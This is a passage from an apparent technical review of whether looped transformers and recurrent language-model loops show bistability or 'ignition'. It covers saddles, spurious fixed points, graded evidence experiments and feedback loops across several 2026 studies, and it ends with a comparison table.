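Slow escape from a saddle can look like bistability. Suppose disturbances grow by 10% per loop in a saddle's unstable direction. A state that starts 0.001 from the boundary needs about 72 loops to move one unit away, and a state that starts 0.000001 from it needs about 145. If the experimenter stops at 100 loops, the first run has moved away from the saddle and the second still gives the answer found there. The runs would appear to have settled in different states, although both have the same destination.

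When Lai and colleagues decoded the states near these saddles, they found answers that were almost right, such as a Sudoku grid with a repeated digit or a path into a dead end.

However, their method cannot establish how often these models have more than one attractor. They excluded a slice from the main statistics if fewer than 90% of its starts reached the model's final solution, because the model was then multistable or inconsistent. The main statistics therefore omit the cases that matter most for bistability. A slice could also be included even if almost 4,000 of its 40,000 starts ended somewhere else.

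The model did show multistability earlier in training. It was a small looped transformer trained to solve eight equations in eight unknowns, where each unknown could be 0, 1 or 2 and the arithmetic was modulo 3, giving 6,561 candidate answers. At first, many answers were stable fixed points, most of them wrong, and the model's state settled smoothly into a nearby one. After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong answers lost their stability and became saddles. Accuracy rose abruptly, and states began to wander past the old wrong answers on their way to the correct one.

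So this model became competent by losing stable states, and the planning network of Jensen and colleagues may have done the same. Good solvers may therefore be less likely than poor ones to be bistable.

### Stable wrong answers

The clearest examples of multistability in these models are *spurious fixed points*, stable states that decode to a wrong answer. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) found them in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a 27-million-parameter model that solves puzzles by repeating a block of computation called a segment.

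Averaged over many Sudoku puzzles, the model's error fell smoothly from one segment to the next. On individual puzzles, it usually stayed flat for many segments and then dropped abruptly to nearly zero, or never dropped. In some failures, the state settled at a fixed point while the answer was still wrong.

Ren and Liu examined one puzzle in which the model stayed at a wrong answer for a while before reaching the right one. They restarted it from many points on a plane that contained both states. The model reached the correct state within one or two segments when it started nearer to that state, but stayed at the wrong state for many segments or permanently when it started nearer to the wrong one. A clear line separated the two regions. They also counted rule violations in the decoded grids along the path from the wrong state to the correct one. The count rose slightly and then fell to zero,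 as if the model had to cross a small barrier.

This is close to the direct test for bistability. But a state that leaves the wrong answer after many segments was never at a true attractor. For some starts, the wrong answer may have been a slow point or one of the saddles that Lai and colleagues describe. Eigenvalues at the wrong state, or much longer runs, would distinguish these cases. The plane is also only a two-dimensional slice of the state space.

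Even the correct answer was not always stable. When Ren and Liu gave the model Sudoku grids with only one row or one cell missing, it kept the right answer about 75% of the time. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data fixed this. Whether the model gets trapped also depends partly on logically irrelevant details, such as how the digits are labelled. Taking a majority vote over nine relabelled versions of each puzzle raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55.0% to 73.2%.

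In *Flow Reasoning Models*, Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues (2026) traced stable errors to how they had trained their model, which repeatedly revises its own predicted solution. During ordinary training, the model received predictions made in a single pass, but in use it received predictions it had already revised many times. On hard Sudoku puzzles, successive predictions changed less and less while their error grew. The size of the last change predicted whether the answer was correct no better than chance.

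Helbling and colleagues then trained the model on predictions from its own repeated revisions, a method they call Fixed-Point Forcing. The share of puzzles solved rose from 32.6% to 99.2%, and settling became a good sign that the answer was right. These measurements establish that the model can settle confidently on a wrong answer, but not that a correct attractor existed for the same puzzle, because a system's only stable state can be a wrong answer.

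Another training method directly discourages multistability. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) starts every run from a new random state, so training penalises a model whose answer to a puzzle changes with the starting state. Developers who want reliable answers will usually want this consistency, which is a further reason to expect fewer rival attractors in better models.

Spurious fixed points are only partial evidence for ignition, because neither state is a resting state in which the stimulus has failed to gain access. Both are complete candidate answers to a puzzle that remains in view. Ren and Liu's model selects between contents, which a workspace would also have to do, but their experiment does not include a stimulus too weak to trigger anything.

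### Graded evidence that disappears during a trial

*Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* (Kim, 2026) comes closest to an ignition experiment. Kim trained very small looped transformers, with states of 16 numbers, to decide whether a piece of evidence h was positive or negative. In some trials the evidence disappeared partway through, and the network had to keep its decision without it. Training also penalized states that kept moving.

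Kim then followed the fixed point for one decision while raising the evidence for the other. At one setting, ten networks from different random starts all reached perfect accuracy, but they did so in different ways:

- In five networks, the fixed point for the disfavoured decision met a saddle and vanished, as in the self-exciting unit.
- In one, it became unstable, and the state circled it before escaping at a higher level of evidence.
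- In one, it stayed stable at every level of evidence tested.
- Three networks had only one stable state.

Seven of the ten networks were therefore bistable when evidence was weak. The other three presumably held the decision in activity that faded too slowly to disappear before the trial ended. The type of solution often changed with the random starting weights but rarely with how often the evidence disappeared. Eight of the ten networks had their final type of solution after 250 training steps, long before the error stopped falling.

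Networks with identical architecture, training and accuracy can therefore differ in whether they have a second stable state. The proportion of seven in ten is also not a reliable estimate for other models, because Kim's penalty on moving states favoured solutions that settle.

Unlike the other studies of looped models, this experiment both varies the evidence and removes it. Its result still differs from ignition because the two states represent opposite decisions, with no "unnoticed" state, and because a single small block has no separate parts for a decision to spread between.

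Kim's analysis also suggests a clue an assessor could look for without access to the weights. Just beyond the level of evidence at which a fixed point vanishes, its ghost delays the state. As in the earlier ghost examples, the delay is inversely proportional to the square root of the distance from that level, and Kim's predictions matched the measured times to within a few percent in seven networks. If many problems lie at different distances from this level, the share still unsolved after N loops falls as 1/N², so doubling the number of loops cuts that share to a quarter.

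Escape from a simple saddle gives a different pattern. If disturbances grow by 10% per loop and starting distances are spread evenly near the boundary, going from 50 to 100 loops reduces the share of unsolved problems by a factor of about 117. Loop counts could therefore help distinguish a vanished fixed point from a saddle, although a mixture of easy and hard problems could obscure the difference.

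### Looped language models

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) studied four language models that repeat a group of layers: Huginn, Ouro, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to use loops. The researchers ran the models on 256 school mathematics problems and compared the state after each layer with the state after the same layer in the 128th loop.

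Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama settled quickly, but their layers did not all settle at the same state. For example, suppose a model repeats two layers, the first of which adds 3 to a number and the second of which halves it. Starting from 3, the number becomes 6, then 3, then 6 again. This is a cycle if we look after every layer, but a fixed point at 3 if we look only after the second. Both descriptions refer to the same attractor, so counting the states after different layers as separate stable states would be a mistake.

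Ouro kept drifting and never settled. Blayney and colleagues also found that the states of a few tokens in other models kept circling or sliding. Huginn's fast settling fits the simple explanation of its steep rise on the Ignition Index.

None of this measures the number of attractors. Each run was compared with its own later state, so it would appear to settle even if a different starting state led to a different attractor. The spectral radii of 0.24 to 0.52 reported for the stable models don't determine the number either, because they describe only the linear part of the update. The linear part of Kim's networks had a spectral radius of 0.90, and most of those networks were bistable.

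The missing experiment is to run one prompt from many random internal states and compare the endpoints. This is possible with Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama, which all begin from a random state. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) compares random and fixed starting states in a 730-million-parameter model, but it says that its tests do not directly measure whether different starts reach the same result. The fixed start did better on six of ten benchmarks. If developers adopt a fixed start, normal use will no longer reveal a second basin, and assessors will have to set the starting state themselves.

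Receiving the prompt again in every loop, a design known as *input injection*, also affects whether a model settles. The three models that settled all use it. Blayney and colleagues found that removing it made every untrained network they tested unstable. Ouro has no input injection and receives the prompt only as its starting state.

Bistability means different things with and without input injection. With input injection, each prompt defines its own system, which can have a single attractor. Without it, all prompts of a given length are starting states of one system. If that system had only one attracting fixed point, it would eventually lose the information about which prompt it had received. Keeping that information indefinitely would require many stable states or a continuous attractor, so finding several stable states would show ordinary memory for the prompt.

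Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, found two ways models of this kind fail. They trained small networks on four-digit addition with four loops, then ran them for longer. When they applied normalisation, which rescales the activity, inside the loop's main pathway but not to its total, the state grew and drifted away. When they applied it to the total, the state remained bounded but settled where the answers were poor. Such failures have practical consequences. Ouro's accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 20.47% from its peak after eight loops.

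Yang and colleagues reduced the fall to 8.26% by penalising a large spectral radius during training. This penalty encourages stable fixed points but does not limit their number, since two attractors can both have a spectral radius below 1.

### An answer can settle before the state does

Some looped models oscillate for a long time near a fixed point. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) removes these oscillations by damping, which moves the state only part of the way to its next value. With half-steps, an eigenvalue λ becomes 1 + ½(λ − 1). An unstable oscillation with λ = −1.05 becomes stable, with λ = −0.025, but a saddle with λ = 1.1 remains unstable, with λ = 1.05. Damping can therefore turn an oscillating point into an attractor without removing such a saddle between two basins. An assessor should apply the same damping as the deployed model.

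Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, tested whether slow oscillations delay the rest of the computation. They took the model from *Fixed-Point Reasoners* when it was close to a correct solution, removed only the oscillating part of its state and let it continue normally. The median settling time fell from 218 to 162 layer passes. Suppressing the oscillation throughout the run, including before the answer had stabilised, made the model less accurate, so some of the oscillation helps solve the puzzle.

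They then built a model in which each token's state consists of complex numbers, and rotating all of them by the same angle leaves the output unchanged. The model stops when nothing except these angles is changing. On hard Sudoku puzzles it stopped after a median of 27 steps, with 99.9% of its answers correct at that point, compared with 122 steps and 91.1% for the earlier model. On mazes it stopped slightly later than the earlier model, after 42 steps instead of 36.

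For such a model, the direct test for bistability requires removing the rotation before comparing runs. Two runs could end at different angles, and so in different raw states, even though those states are equivalent in the model. Without this step, an analyst could mistake the whole ring of angles for a memory. Early stopping does not itself indicate ignition, because it concerns when a computation is complete, not whether a weak stimulus triggered it.

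### Language models fed their own output

An ordinary language model becomes part of a recurrent system when its output returns as input. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) studied an artificial version of this loop in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Jones averaged the internal representations of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and fed the average back after the same fixed prompt, rather than feeding back a single chosen token.

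Jones varied the sampling temperature and added a steering vector to the model's internal activity. The vector was built from the difference between philosophical and neutral sentences. As these settings changed, the loop moved between repeating cycles and chaos, and some cycles appeared or vanished in saddle-node bifurcations. Jones used interval arithmetic to prove that, at one setting of a 0.5-billion-parameter model, an attracting two-step cycle and an attracting three-step cycle coexist.

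This rigorously proves that a released language model is bistable. The proof is feasible in 896 dimensions because the computer only has to check small regions around two known cycles. It does not rule out further attractors. A search for ordinary fixed points would miss both cycles.

The result has little bearing on ignition in normal use, because the system has a fixed prompt and a single averaged token, whereas in text generation the context grows and the model selects actual tokens. Jones also held the steering constant instead of applying it as a brief stimulus. The proof does show that nothing in a standard transformer prevents bistability once its output feeds back into it.

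In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, continue its own writing for 30 steps. Kaplanski inserted between 5 and 400 tokens of plausible but diverting text, converted the recent text into numerical representations and sorted these into clusters. A run counted as switched if it ended in a different cluster from the matching run without the inserted text.

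With about 40 inserted tokens, half of the runs switched clusters. But two undisturbed runs also ended in different clusters about 35% of the time, because the model samples its words at random. Switching levelled off near 67%, so the insertion added at most about 32 percentage points.

How often a change lasted depended on how much of its history the loop kept. When it kept only the last 12,000 characters, about 16% of runs moved to a new cluster and were still there at the end, regardless of the dose. Under a looser criterion, which required only that the run had left its original cluster, the figure reached 36% at 400 tokens. When the loop kept its full history, the figure under the looser criterion passed 50% at about 400 tokens and levelled off at 75–80%.

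With the full history, the inserted text remained in the context, so the apparent persistence occurred while the stimulus was still present. The effect was much weaker with the shorter memory, which is a fairer test because the insertion drops out after 10 to 15 steps. In another version, where each output replaced the previous text, nearly all runs appeared to switch, but mainly because the insertion itself became the new state. When the model could read the insertion but the insertion did not replace the state, only 12–32% of runs switched.

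Kaplanski calls the regimes "attractor-like" and warns that they measure where texts fall and do not prove that the model contains classical attractors. This caution is justified because the clustering method divides any collection of texts into the requested number of groups (12 in the main analysis), even if the texts vary continuously. Moving between groups therefore does not require crossing a basin boundary.

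### Which parts of an ignition test these studies covered

No study in the table tested whether a high state spreads through separate parts of a system and depends on them to sustain itself. "Persistence" means that the researchers removed the stimulus and checked what remained.

| System | State analysed | Attractors found | Graded stimulus | Persistence | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous Thought Machine (*Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*) | neurons' activity, with memory and history frozen | one for each image and tick where the activity settled | no | no | no |
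| Four looped puzzle solvers (Lai and colleagues) | internal state, from a slice of starting states | mostly one answer per puzzle, after excluding multistable slices | no, only puzzle difficulty | no | no |
| Small solver of equations (Lai and colleagues) | internal state during training | many wrong answers early, then the correct one | no | no | no |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model (Ren and Liu) | internal state between segments | correct and wrong answers to the same puzzle | no | no | no |
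| Flow Reasoning Model (Helbling and colleagues) | predicted solution fed back to the model | stable wrong answers, mostly removed by better training | no | no | no |
| Small looped transformers (Kim) | full internal state | two decisions in seven of ten networks, one state in three | yes | yes | no |
| Four looped language models (Blayney and colleagues) | state after each layer | a repeating path in three models, drift in Ouro; rival attractors not tested | no | no | no |
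| Averaged-token loop (Jones) | representation fed back as input | cycles of two and three steps at the same setting | steering and temperature, both held constant | no | no |
| Text loop (Kaplanski) | clusters of recent text | clusters that may not be attractors | yes, by number of tokens | partly, with the shorter memory | no |
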